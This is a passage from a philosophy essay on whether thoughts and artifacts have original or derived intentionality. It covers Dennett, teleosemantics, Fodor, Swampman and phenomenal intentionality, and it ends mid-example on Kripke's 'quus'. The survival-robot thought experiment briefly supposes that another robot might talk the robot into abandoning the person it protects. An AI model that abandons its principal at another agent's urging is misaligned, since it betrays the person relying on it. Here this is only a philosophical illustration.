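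The comparison shows that what a state is about can depend on its surroundings and history. Tyler Burge, one of the philosophers Dennett criticizes, already accepted this about people. But it doesn't follow that there is no fact of the matter. Marta can be the tallest person in one room and not in the next without changing height, and in each room it is a fact whether she is the tallest. When Jones arrives, it is natural to say that he has made a mistake, since all his thoughts about horses have come from dealing with horses. After he has ridden schmorses for thirty years, it is much less clear what he means.

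There is also a difference between Jones and the machine. Somebody gives the machine its job, and nobody seems to have given Jones one.

### The survival robot

Dennett's next example is meant to remove that difference. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way to live that long is to lie in hibernation until 2401. Someone or something has to protect your capsule and keep it cold for about four hundred years, and you can't count on your distant descendants to do it. You could put the capsule in a building with a good supply of water and sunlight. But a building cannot get out of the way if someone decides to put a freeway there. So you build a giant robot to carry the capsule around. (Dennett notes that plants and animals differ in roughly the same way.)

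You will be unconscious, so the robot will have to find energy, notice dangers and make its own plans. If other people have had the same idea, it may have to compete or ally with their robots. It will set itself further goals, some of which may take a century to reach. Another robot might talk it into abandoning you. It can also monitor its own states and report what it takes them to mean, which the vending machine could not do. Yet if artifacts can have only derived intentionality, all of the robot's plans and opinions get their meaning from your wish to stay alive.

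Dennett then points out that we are in much the same position as the robot. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins described living bodies as "survival machines" for genes. Genes cannot react to a predator or look for food. But genes that helped to build bodies capable of these things left more copies of themselves. We now have interests of our own, and they can conflict with the spread of our genes, just as the robot's projects can conflict with your survival. The argument goes like this:

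1. If something has its intentionality because it was designed to serve an end outside itself, then its intentionality is derived, however sophisticated it may be.
2. Human beings have their intentionality because natural selection shaped them in ways that preserved their genes.
3. Selection by evolution counts as design in the same sense as the work of an engineer.
4. Therefore, human intentionality is derived.

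In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) says he was astonished that philosophers dismissed this as too radical, since the biology behind it is uncontested. But the uncontested biology supports only premise 2. Biologists can agree that selection produced bodies that tend to preserve genes without agreeing that our thoughts get their meaning from selection, as a shopping list gets its meaning from a shopper. Dennett needs premise 3 to support that claim about meaning.

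### Four conclusions

It isn't obvious what Dennett wants to conclude. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who defend original intentionality, distinguished four claims in 2005 that he appears to make:

- People do not have original intentionality.
- The only intentionality that people have is derived.
- The two supposed kinds of intentionality do not really differ.
- Nothing at all has original intentionality.

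Adams and Aizawa argue that Dennett establishes none of these claims about the contents of thoughts. The claims also fit together badly. If there is no distinction between original and derived intentionality, it makes no sense to say that humans have only one of them. And if humans have derived intentionality, they must get it from something. Dennett names natural selection as the source and says that, if anything has original intentionality, natural selection "deserves the honor". This is hard to reconcile with saying that there is no original intentionality.

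Dennett's claims are consistent if he uses "original" in two senses. In the first, a thing's intentionality is original if it comes from no further source, so natural selection has original intentionality and we don't. In the second, a thought's intentionality is original only if the thought has a perfectly definite meaning in itself, regardless of its role in anything larger, and nothing has original intentionality by that standard.

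But an argument for one of these claims is not an argument for the other. A thought could be vague even if it didn't get its content from anything else, and a well-drafted contract can be very precise even though it gets its meaning from the people who wrote it.

### Does evolution have any intentionality to lend?

Searle would say that selfish genes, like thirsty lawns, have only as-if intentionality, so ours cannot derive from theirs. Dennett sees the difficulty and asks, "How could the literal depend on the metaphorical?" He grants that genes are stupid and that they benefit from the design process without designing anything. In his account, the designer is natural selection, or "Mother Nature", which has no foresight and does not represent anything.

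Dennett answers that selection still resembles a mind in an important way. Hearts pump blood and also make a rhythmic sound, but selection favored them for the pumping, not the sound. Dennett compares this to George IV, who wondered whether Scott was the author of *Waverley* but did not wonder whether Scott was Scott. In both cases, replacing one description with another that fits the same thing can make a true statement false, which Chisholm took as a sign of intentionality.

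The resemblance is superficial. Explanations are generally sensitive to which feature we mention. Having a heart helps explain why an animal can get heart failure, and having kidneys doesn't, even if every animal with one has the other. Nobody infers from this that heart failure is about anything. Fodor later went to the opposite extreme and argued that without a mind there could be no fact about which of two linked traits selection had favored. That seems too strong, at least for hearts, because pumping blood kept animals alive and the thumping sound didn't, even before anyone thought about it.

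Dennett also argues that biologists can't do without the intentional stance. Many animals, from fish to humans, have nerve circuits that respond strongly to patterns with a vertical line of symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg asked what would have had this symmetry before there were church facades and suspension bridges. Plants and landscapes don't, but an animal facing you does. So the circuits probably serve to warn an animal that another is looking at it. Dennett thinks we make discoveries like this by asking what Mother Nature had in mind.

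Millikan agrees that we would miss important patterns if we stopped talking about functions, but she sees no need to talk about nature's beliefs or reasoning. Nothing in natural selection resembles an inference. Her point fits Braitenberg's case well, because he had to ask what the circuits did for the animals that had them but could do so without treating evolution as a thinker.

If selection has no intentionality, Dennett's argument has a serious problem. Human intentionality would then have a cause but would not come from the intentionality of anything else, which is all that "original" has to mean. Dennett could reply that once the intentional stance proves useful, there is no further question whether selection *really* has intentionality. But people must already have thoughts to find the stance useful. He could instead say that the patterns in evolution existed before anyone noticed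 them. That is true, but they are patterns of survival and reproduction, and it is hard to see what would make them about anything.

### Explaining a mind and giving it content

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, gives two reasons to doubt that our intentionality counts as derived just because selection explains it.

One objection to Dennett's view is that selection may not explain why any individual has the traits it has. Suppose a mutation gives a female animal a useful trait and her daughter inherits it, while the mother's brother lacks the trait and dies young. Elliott Sober argued that the daughter has the trait because of the mutation and inheritance, and that her uncle's death had nothing to do with it. On this view, selection only removes animals; it does not create traits. Karen Neander replied that selection does help to create traits when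 it works over many generations, because each change that survives is a starting point for the next. Her reply is persuasive for something as complicated as a brain, which no single mutation could produce. But philosophers of biology still disagree, and Nanay notes that Dennett needs Neander's side to be right.

Nanay's other reason is that something can partly explain a thing without the thing being derived from it. His shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it that morning, but we wouldn't say that its color is derived from his carefulness. He thinks a function is derived from a design only if the design is enough to explain it. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone designed it, or its type, to open them. But selection acted on your ancestors' hearts, not on yours, so it can give your heart a function only if your heart belongs to the same type as theirs.

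Nanay argues that Dennett can't say what makes different hearts the same type of organ. It can't be their shape, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Shared genes aren't enough either, since an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian but is not a foreleg. And we can't appeal to the heart's function, because that is what needs explaining.

This part of his case is less convincing than the shirt example. We could stop tracing a heart's ancestry at the point where hearts began to spread or survive because they pumped. That requires knowing what the ancestral hearts did, but not what function the present one has. The objection would also threaten the ordinary claim that selection gives hearts a function, which is a lot to give up in order to refute Dennett.

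The more important difference is where the content comes from. The vending machine's state Q is about quarters because the engineers who built it already had thoughts about quarters. Natural selection has no thoughts, so Marta's thoughts about milk can't have got their content from it in the same way.

The difference between purpose and content is easy to overlook in the machine because the two go together. The machine is *for* detecting quarters, and its state Q is *about* quarters. But evolution can give an animal's behavior a purpose without giving the animal a thought about that purpose. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. This gets rid of rivals for its adoptive parents' attention, but, as Dennett says, the chick surely has no inkling of that. Similarly, we may get thirsty because thirst helped to preserve our ancestors' genes, but when Marta wants a drink, she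 isn't wanting to preserve her genes.

Dennett would answer that a mental state, like an item on a paper list, gets its meaning from its role in a larger scheme of purposes. That may be true, but Neander, who also explains content by biological function, counts such content as original because natural selection is not itself about anything.

### Is there always a fact about what a thought means?

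Dennett also claims that no thought has a perfectly definite meaning in itself. No official manual lists what each part of a living thing is for. If two accounts of an organ's function are equally well supported, he says, there is no fact about which is right, and the same goes for the meanings of mental states. He doesn't think a human designer's intentions always settle an object's function, since someone might try hard to make a pocket watch and produce something that is useless as a watch but works very well as a paperweight.

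If our thoughts get their meaning the same way the vending machine's states do, we have no special authority about what we mean. Dennett quotes Saul Kripke, who calls it bizarre to suppose that he has only indirect access to whether he means addition by "plus". Kripke's reaction is natural, but feeling sure that we mean something definite is weak evidence that we do. People often discover that a word they have used confidently for years was ambiguous.

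The best example for Dennett is a tribe whose members use the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas they sometimes find in their marshes. The gas has always been methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene, a different gas of the same general family, they call it glug too. This is a mistake if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gas in the family. The tribe knows no chemistry, and nothing its members have said or done favors either meaning, so Dennett concludes that there is no fact about which meaning is correct.

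He is probably right about glug, but the indeterminacy is limited, since nobody could reasonably interpret the tribe as talking about frogs. Millikan holds that indeterminacy is usually local in this way and doesn't spread through all of a person's thoughts. She also warns against confusing missing evidence with missing facts, since something definite may have happened in evolution even if it left no trace. One of her examples of indeterminacy is a stereoscope, which shows a different picture to each eye. You seem to see a single picture, and there may be no answer as to which one it is. But the device removes the conditions in which eyes normally work, so the example gives us no reason to doubt what people see when they look at a cup.

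*The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (Dennett 1990) considers these kinds of interpretation together. Dennett often supports his view with W. V. Quine's thesis that incompatible translations of a whole language could fit all the evidence equally well. Bennett thinks this thesis has almost nothing to do with Dennett's real interests and only makes him more enemies. Bennett has a point, because the case of glug is plausible whether or not Quine was right.

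Indeterminacy would not make our intentionality derived. The tribe's thoughts about glug may be unclear, but that doesn't mean the thoughts came from someone else.

### Can a designed system have original intentionality?

Premise 1 is that a system designed to serve an outside end has only derived intentionality. Some of the philosophers Dennett criticizes don't believe this. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle allowed that people could build a machine that really thought, if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he denied that running a program was enough.

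Fred Dretske, by contrast, thought that we could in principle build an artifact that *acquired* original intentionality, though not one that had it from the start, as he wrote in a letter that Dennett quotes. The artifact's states would have to get their functions from its own learning and not from the engineers' plans. Fodor objected that Dretske's account needs a sharp line between learning what a state means and using it, because the system can make mistakes only after learning ends, and nothing marks that point.

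Dennett added that if learning can give content to the states of an individual, natural selection should be able to give content to innate states over the history of a species. This seems right. He infers that content from learning is derived, because content from selection is. But one could equally infer that both are original, since neither process has thoughts from which content could be derived.

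Ordinary cases also count against premise 1. A couple may have a child because they want someone to take over the farm. Their plan helps explain why she exists, and perhaps why they raise her as they do, but it is not what makes her belief that it will rain about rain.

The survival robot could be similar. Suppose that in 2250 it learns to recognize a kind of fuel that nobody had imagined when you built it. Its states can't get their meaning from your thoughts about that fuel, because you had none. You gave the robot the ability to learn and a goal that makes fuel worth finding. If everything it does for the sake of that goal has borrowed meaning, we would have to say the same about a person driven by hunger to learn which mushrooms are safe to eat, and that person's knowledge doesn't seem borrowed.

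None of this shows that the robot has original intentionality. Perhaps it would need to be conscious, or to have functions that no engineer can simply assign. But if it lacks original intentionality, it must be because it lacks something of this sort, not merely because somebody designed it.

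## Can information or biological function give a state content of its own?

Natural selection has no thoughts from which ours could derive their content, but it might still explain how content arises. Since the late 1970s, many philosophers have tried to explain what makes an inner state be about something, using only terms that a physicist or biologist could accept. They avoid words like "means", "believes" and "interprets", because an account that relied on them would assume what it set out to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the question of what makes a state a representation at all from the question of what makes it represent one thing and not another. Most of the work has addressed the second question. An answer must also allow for the possibility that a state misrepresents something.

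Suppose that when Marta sees a horse, her brain goes into a state, H. On dark nights, seeing a cow sometimes puts her into H as well. We would like to say that H means *horse*, and that on those nights Marta mistakes a cow for a horse. It is hard to find a fact that makes this the right description.

### Information and the disjunction problem

Smoke carries information about fire whether or not anyone sees it. Fred Dretske built a theory of content on this idea in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). In a version that he used later, a state R indicates a condition C if C obtains and, given suitable background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. (His original definition also mentioned what the receiver of the information already knows. That had to go, since knowledge is itself about things.)

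Indication is too strict to be content because it leaves no room for error. If H sometimes occurs when there is only a cow in the field, H does not indicate a horse. At best it indicates that there is a horse or a cow in the dark, and Marta is never wrong about that. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A looser theory, on which H means whatever causes it, has the same problem, because each new cause becomes part of what H means and so no occurrence of H counts as a mistake. Those causes might include a surgeon's electrode, or someone asking Marta what a Clydesdale is.

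One repair is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives Fodor's two reasons for rejecting it. First, even if only horses cause H in good light, H might mean *horse in good light* rather than just *horse*. Second, even if H means *horse* at noon, the repair doesn't explain why H should still mean *horse* at midnight, when *horse or cow* fits its causes better.

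Dretske's own solution was that Marta's lessons fix what H means. A teacher shows her horses in daylight and corrects her until she gets them right, and from then on it is an error if a cow sets off H. We have already seen the objection that nothing marks the end of the lessons, but Fodor raised a deeper one. If a cow had wandered past on a dark night during the lessons, it would have set off H, so we could just as well say that Marta learned to detect horses or cows-in-the-dark. Saying that the teacher *meant* her to learn about horses doesn't solve the problem, because it explains the content of H by the content of the teacher's thoughts.

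Robert Rupert suggested in 1999 that a mental term for a natural kind means the kind whose members trigger it most reliably. If nine in ten of the horses Marta meets trigger her mental term H, but only one in fifty of the cows do, then H means *horse*, even if she meets so many cows that they trigger it more often. This is an improvement, but it has some odd results. A city child may think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes oink?" than on meeting a pig, and on Rupert's proposal the child's thoughts would be about the question.

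A theory must also solve the distality problem by explaining why H is about the horse rather than the pattern on Marta's retinas. The horse affects her only through light and her retinas, and the retinal pattern is at least as closely connected with H as the horse is. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examine eight purely probabilistic theories and 240 hybrids of them, and treat solving the disjunction and distality problems together as a separate challenge. Solving both is hard because the tighter we make the connection in order to exclude cows, the more the retinal pattern looks like the best candidate for what H is about.

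### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's solution starts from the thought that mistakes depend on correct uses, but not the other way round. Cows on dark nights produce H only because horses do. If horses stopped producing H, cows would stop too. But if Marta bought better glasses, cows would stop producing H and horses would carry on. Roughly, then, H means *horse* if:

- it is a law that horses cause H;
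- anything else that causes H does so only because horses do, while horses do not depend on it in the same way;
- the dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which cause came first.

The last condition rules out cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivating isn't a thought about food. The theory also handles the question about Clydesdales, and it doesn't require a teacher or a list of normal conditions.

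Critics ask why such a dependence should exist. H is a pattern of electrical and chemical activity, and it is unclear why a cow could cause it only because a horse can. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that an electrode could produce H even if horses never did. For cows, the natural explanation is that Marta takes the cow for a horse, but this relies on meaning, which the dependence was supposed to explain.

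Saying instead that the cow produces H because it has a horselike outline in the dark doesn't give Fodor the dependence he wants, because the outline is a fact about the cow. If horses evolved a different shape, they might stop producing H, and the cow would go on producing it. To get the dependence, we have to imagine the link between horses and H breaking in some other way, perhaps because Marta no longer uses H for horses. But her using H for horses is what we were trying to explain. Fodor's conditions may well describe how mistakes are related to correct uses, but that relation looks more like a result of H's having content than an explanation of it.

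### How selection could make error possible

Teleosemantics adds biological function. Suppose that some rabbits have brain cells that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. The theory gets from there to error in four steps:

1. Dogs overlook rabbits that freeze, so these rabbits leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit the cells.
2. Many generations later, rabbits have the cells *because* firing when dogs were near kept their ancestors alive. Doing this is therefore the cells' function.
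3. A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland is still for secreting melatonin, even if it can't secrete any.
4. So if the cells fire at a tree stump, they have failed to do what they are for. This failure is misrepresentation.

The function is a fact about the past. It doesn't depend on anyone's approval, and it doesn't imply that the rabbit morally ought to freeze.

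H doesn't have to be innate. Most defenders of teleosemantics think that states can be selected through learning as well as through evolution. H may have kept its role in Marta's brain because it led her to fetch a saddle when there was a horse to put it on. Fetching a saddle for a cow is no use to her, so something has gone wrong when a cow triggers H.

Dretske combined function with information in 1986 by proposing that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. As Feser (2010) explains, when a faulty doorbell rings by itself, the ring still means that someone has pushed the button, because the doorbell's function is to indicate that. But we gave the doorbell that function. Dretske needed one that no one had assigned, so he looked for it in bacteria.

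Some ocean bacteria need water with little oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them, called magnetosomes, steer them toward magnetic north and so down into the sediment, where there is less oxygen. If we hold a bar magnet nearby, we can lead them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. This seems to be an example of what Dretske was looking for, "nature's way of making a mistake", but whether it is one depends on the magnets' function. If their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, their indication was wrong. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, it was correct, and we changed the field. Selection favored the magnets because they indicated low oxygen by indicating the field's direction, so both descriptions fit their history.

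Dretske answered that only creatures that learn have states with definite contents. Marta can recognize a horse by its shape, its smell or the sound of its hooves, and next year she may learn another way. So H has no fixed list of nearby signs to be about, and the horse is what the signs have in common. But then no animal could misperceive anything until it had learned something, which is hard to believe. Dretske seems to have dropped the general requirement by 1988. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to get representation by combining correlation with function fails, although parts of the failure point to a better theory.

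### The system that uses the signal

Ruth Millikan's theory focuses more on what happens after a signal occurs. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail and the other beavers dive. Millikan calls these other beavers the signal's consumers. Diving has helped beavers only when there was danger, so a splash means that there is danger at that place and time. A honeybee's dance works the same way but carries more detail. The length and direction of one part of the dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, and the other bees find the nectar only if the correspondence holds.

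Producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its muscles. Papineau (2016) puts the idea in a formula in *Teleosemantics*. Suppose a system whose biological purpose is to achieve some end E responds to a state R with behavior B. Then R represents the condition C that ensures B leads to E.

This formula does not include the usual cause of R. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. Papineau imagines that clouds and airplanes cause most of their eagle calls. The call would still mean *eagle*, because looking up helps a monkey only when there is an eagle. A signal that is usually wrong can still be useful, because a false alarm only wastes a moment, while missing an eagle can be fatal. By the same reasoning, the bacteria near the bar magnet do misrepresent,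 since swimming toward magnetic north helped their ancestors only when it took them away from oxygen.

This also gives Papineau a way to stop the regress of interpreters. The other beavers interpret the splash, in a sense, by diving rather than by having a further thought about what it means. If their interpretation needs no content, we don't have to ask where its content comes from.

### The frog and the fly

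A frog flicks its tongue at passing flies. It also flicks its tongue at specks of dirt, if they are small, dark and moving. Fodor asked what the state in the frog's brain represents, and he doubted that selection could settle it. Defenders of teleosemantics have given different answers:

| What the state represents | Defender | Reason | Is it an error to snap at dirt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Millikan | Snapping helped ancestral frogs only when it got them food | Yes |
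| A flying insect | Papineau | The prey-catching system is specifically for catching insects; swallowing and digesting them are jobs for other parts of the frog | Yes |
| A small, dark, moving thing | Karen Neander | Selection cannot have favored a sensitivity that frogs never had, and their eyes are not sensitive to nutritional value | No |

Neander's answer allows the frog to make mistakes, though it seems to leave little room for them. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own leg, and Neander can call that a mistake.

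The opposite worry about Millikan's answer is that it makes the content too rich. An infected fly does a frog no good, and neither does a healthy one with a crow nearby. So why doesn't the state mean *uninfected food with no crow about*? Millikan replies that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or crows, so the eye can't have the function of indicating them. Food is different, because a small, dark, moving shape is at least some evidence of it. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the signal's content depend partly on what produces the signal, which is Neander's point.

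Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to test theories like Millikan's. Kimu are prey to the snorf, which hunt in the valleys at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that occurs when they see something red and makes them approach it. These kimu climb the nearest hill each morning to see the red sunrise, and so they avoid the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here, even though a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

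Papineau suggests that this sounds absurd because we are imagining too much. If the state does nothing except get the kimu out of danger, *safe* isn't such a bad translation. We think of it as *red* because we picture animals that could also use it to find apples or avoid blood. Only redness would make all of those animals' actions succeed, so Papineau's theory would give the answer we expect. The same goes for H. Marta uses it when she fetches a saddle, warns a child not to stand behind the animal or sits down to draw it, and all three would fail if the animal were a cow. A frog uses its state for one thing, so it is not surprising that we find it hard to choose a translation. Bergman argued in 2021 that the indeterminacy in the frog's case is mild, much like vagueness, and that we have good reason to think it doesn't spread to human beliefs.

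Current work is mostly about two other problems, one of which is distality again. Neander held that the state is about the object because selection favored responding to light from the object as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse. Peter Schulte thinks this fails in some cases, including some involving smell. He gives a central role to perceptual constancies, which keep a thing's apparent color or size steady when the light or the distance changes. In a forthcoming paper listed by PhilArchive, Lance Balthazar uses color constancy and the chemistry of color to raise difficulties for this approach.

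The other problem is that teleosemantics may imply that representations are nearly everywhere. Tyler Burge objects that it attributes them to plants and bacteria, which adds nothing to our explanations of what these organisms do. Millikan's theory arguably does apply to every living thing. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) is a little stricter, requiring that a system be able to produce its result in response to different inputs. By this standard, a plant that closes its flowers only when it gets cold has no representations, but one that closes them in response to either cold or darkness might just qualify. Schulte would require constancies, which would exclude more cases. Teleosemantics therefore need not imply that a seedling represents the light, but its defenders need a reason for their restrictions other than wanting to exclude such cases.

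Teleosemantic theories also have to explain thoughts about quarks, carburetors and tomorrow. Tomorrow can't cause anything today, and quarks are everywhere, so selection can't have favored animals that detected when one was present. The usual reply is that simple concepts get their contents from selection or learning and that we then combine them. This would explain how someone could want to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia, though no ancestor ever benefited from doing so. The reply may work for the concept of an iPhone, but nobody has worked out how it would apply to the concept of democracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this the most serious objection to teleosemantics, but notes that rival theories have not explained such concepts either.

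### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that a chance collision of particles produces an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman goes home to Davidson's family and makes noises that they take for witty remarks. He has no ancestors, past or designer.

On Fodor's theory, Swampman has thoughts immediately, because their content depends only on what would cause his brain states now. On Dretske's 1981 theory he has none, because he has had no training. He also has none on standard teleosemantics, because his brain states have no history of selection and so have no functions that they could fail to perform. On this view, if he saw a cow in the dark and went to fetch a saddle, he would not be mistaking the cow for a horse.

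Many people find it incredible that Swampman would have no thoughts. One way to avoid this conclusion is to define functions without reference to history. For Bence Nanay, roughly, a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, which gives Swampman functions from the start. Critics doubt that this is a workable account of function. Millikan and Neander instead accept the conclusion. They argue that a Swampman with thoughts only *seems* possible, just as people in 1700 could imagine water that was not H₂O, though there could not have been any. Papineau replies that the possibility of such a Swampman would not matter, because teleosemantics is a theory of what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Schulte objects that if there could be thoughts without selection, we have not reduced thought to selection.

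Swampman doesn't refute teleosemantics. Our reactions to such a bizarre accident are weak evidence, and the water example shows that they can mislead us about what a thing is. But chemists had other evidence that being H₂O explains how water behaves. Swampman behaves just like Davidson, so a critic can fairly ask what content explains if Swampman has none. The best answer is that content explains success. Davidson's actions tend to work because states like his have worked before, whereas Swampman's work by an enormous coincidence. And if learning can create functions, Swampman's success won't remain a coincidence, since after a few weeks of saddling horses he would have states that persist because they helped him do it.

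What Swampman feels is a harder question. If he is conscious and it seems to him that something red is in front of him, he already has a state with content. Dretske would deny that Swampman has Davidson's experiences. Neander and Papineau hold that consciousness can exist without intentionality.

### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that teleosemantics fails even for animals with an ordinary past. They argue that correlation and function can explain how a state guides a frog to a fly, but not how the state could be true or false. They call this the hard problem of content. According to Thompson's (2018) review of their book *Evolving Enactivism*, they rely on Fodor's argument that selection can't determine how frogs represent what they eat, because frogs that eat more flies leave more descendants however they represent them. Hutto and Myin conclude that the frog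 is directed at the fly without representing it, and that content appears only with shared symbols and the practice of making claims.

The best reply so far is Mann and Pain's *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (2021). They note that Hutto and Myin make two demands of a state: that it be true or false, and that it present its object in a particular way.

On truth, Mann and Pain distinguish between correlating with something and having the job of matching it. Tree rings correlate with a tree's age, but they are not *for* anything and can't get it wrong. A beaver's splash has a job because the animals that make it and the animals that respond to it evolved together, and the response determines what the splash has to match. If a beaver slips and hits the water just as a wolf arrives, the splash is still true, even though the wolf had nothing to do with it. Mann and Pain grant that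 Dretske's and Neander's theories, which start from correlations, may be open to the objection. They defend only Millikan's and challenge its critics to say what else truth requires.

John Haugeland argues that biological function is not enough to make a creature objectively wrong. He imagines birds that live among butterflies, some of which are poisonous. Most of the poisonous ones are yellow, so the birds have evolved to avoid yellow butterflies. Because of a quirk in how they detect yellow, they also avoid a generally edible kind with red and green stripes. Haugeland says that the birds do not mistake the stripes for yellow. All healthy birds of the species respond this way, so nothing in their biology makes yellow the target. He thinks a creature can be objectively wrong only if it is committed to things behaving consistently, as we are when we check a color by a second method. Mann and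 Pain reply that such a commitment might itself turn out to be a biological function. Millikan's theory also suggests a more direct reply. The birds need to avoid poison, so their state means something like *poisonous*. The whole species is therefore wrong about the striped butterflies in every generation, even if Haugeland is right that the birds are not wrong about *yellow*.

The other demand is about aspectuality. Fred, who doesn't know that Mark Twain is his neighbor Sam Clemens, reads that Twain has died and is only mildly interested. When he then hears that Clemens has died, he is upset, and he seems to have learned something new. Mann and Pain, following Millikan, say that his two beliefs have the same content and that the difference is in his head, where he has two mental files on one man, with grief attached to only one. This explains Fred's behavior, but anyone who thinks that aspectuality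 belongs to content will feel that Millikan has explained something else.

Mann and Pain also suspect that the dispute over the frog is partly verbal, since both sides agree about what happens in its brain. We can test this by asking whether calling a state false explains more than saying that it failed to do its job. For the frog it hardly does. But if a bee's dance gives the wrong direction, we can use the content of the dance to predict where the other bees will end up. Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being clear on content*, similarly argues for a middle category between mere directedness and full belief. Maps in a rat's brain represent the layout of a place, although they are not beliefs and rats do not make claims. Thompson complains that Hutto and Myin never explain how people could have started making claims if nobody's thoughts had content beforehand.

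### Artifacts that learn

Suppose engineers fit a farm gate with a camera and a program that learns. At first the gate opens at random. The program becomes more likely to repeat what it just did when the gate lets in a horse, and less likely when the gate lets in a cow. After a month, the gate has an internal state that occurs when a horse comes near and, occasionally, when a cow comes near at night.

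If content is just reliable covariation, the state carries information about either horses or cows seen in the dark, so the gate never makes a mistake. On Fodor's theory, the state means *horse* if cows set it off only because horses do. Who built the gate makes no difference, but an electrical fault that set off the state by itself would raise the same problem as the electrode.

Dretske's theory most readily allows a machine's states to have content of their own, because they can get their functions from the machine's own learning. But the objection about the teacher still applies. If the farmer presses a button after each right or wrong answer, the farmer's thoughts about horses seem to determine what the gate has learned. Replacing the button with a scale in the ground would take the farmer out of the daily training, but someone still chose the scale to tell horses from cows.

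Millikan's theory also allows new states to have functions. An octopus may produce a pattern that no octopus has ever worn, and the pattern is still for camouflage because the mechanism that produces it is for camouflage. The gate's new state could get a function from its learning program in the same way. But the program got its own function from its engineers' intentions, and a function that depends on someone's intentions can't make intentionality original. So the gate's state would have real content, and could misrepresent a cow, but that content would be at least partly derived. Papineau's theory leads to a similar result if the farmer's purpose fixes the content.

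On other theories, the gate has no content of its own. Nanay ties functions to an organism's fitness, and the gate is not an organism. Hutto and Myin would deny it content because it does not take part in the practice of making claims.

Shea accepts functions that come from design, so he can say that the gate represents horses without deciding whether its content is original. But he also thinks that a system's states can get functions because they have helped the system survive. If that applies to machines, then once the survival robot had learned to recognize a new fuel and finding that fuel had kept it running, it could have states with functions that nobody gave them.

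## Does original intentionality require consciousness?

Theories of information and function explain content without mentioning experience. Some of them imply that the farm gate has a state that is about horses, though a gate presumably feels nothing. Other philosophers object that these theories leave out experience. They start from phenomenal consciousness, which a state has if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone sees red or has a toothache. A state has *phenomenal intentionality* if it is about something in virtue of what it is like to be in it.

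As Mendelovici and Bourget (2022), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, explain, philosophers in recent decades widely assumed that consciousness and intentionality were independent. On this picture, itches have a feel but are not about anything, while beliefs are about something but have no feel. Those who reject it may be making either of two claims:

- *The weak claim:* some original intentionality is phenomenal.
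- *The strong claim:* all original intentionality is phenomenal, and whatever else is about anything gets its aboutness at least partly from experience.

The weak claim is popular. Even philosophers who explain consciousness as a kind of representation can accept it, since they agree that some states are both conscious and about something. The strong claim is more controversial, but Searle, Kriegel, Mendelovici and Bourget have defended versions of it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), Bourget and Mendelovici call it "moderate", because a few philosophers go further and say that only experiences are about anything. Mendelovici is one of them. Stratman (2021), in a review of Mendelovici's book *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, writes that she identifies original intentionality with consciousness and denies that there is any derived intentionality.

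### A crooked picture

Horgan and Tienson (2002) ask you to imagine a creature whose experience has always been exactly like yours. You know nothing else about it. It might be a brain in a vat, with a computer sending it the signals that your eyes and ears send to your brain. (Suppose the vat and the computer came together by accident, so that no programmer's thoughts are involved.)

You see a picture hanging crooked on a wall, and it seems to the brain that it sees one too. Your experience is accurate only if there is a picture in front of you and it is crooked. The brain's experience is accurate under the same conditions, so it is inaccurate, because there is no picture. It could even seem to the brain that it fetched a level and found that the picture was straight and the wall uneven. Whatever can be inaccurate has content, and the content of the brain's experience can't have come from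 interacting with pictures, since the brain has never been near one.

Horgan and Tienson accept that you can think about Bill Clinton and a brain in a vat cannot, because it has no connection with him. The brain can only have thoughts that purport to be about a man of that name. On their view, experience determines what someone would have to be like to be the man you are thinking of, and your surroundings determine which man, if any, that is.

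The obvious objection is that the brain may not have your experiences. Dretske denied that Swampman had Davidson's experiences, and would say the same here. Horgan and Tienson argue that experience depends only on the brain, because things outside us affect it only by stimulating our senses and then our nerves. That doesn't follow. The sun burns skin only through the radiation that reaches it, but an identical burn from a lamp is not sunburn. Still, it is hard to believe that the look of red depends on its history in the same way, and that a brain in exactly the same state could lack it because its history was different. The premise is therefore more plausible than the argument for it. Wilson objected in 2003 that such reactions to brains in vats already reflect a theory, and that opponents need not share them.

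Brie Gertler raised a different doubt, that an experience's content might produce its feel rather than the other way around. The content of brain states would then need another source, perhaps the way those states interact.

If the argument works, it supports only the weak claim. Experience could give a state content without help from the outside world, but a toad's brain cells might still get content from their function without any experience.

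### Plus or quus?

The second argument is more ambitious. Its defenders say that our thoughts have definite contents, and that no physical or functional facts make those contents definite, but experience does.

Saul Kripke's 1982 example shows the problem. Suppose that Marta has never added a number as large as 57. Let "quus" stand for this operation:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if both numbers are less than 57;
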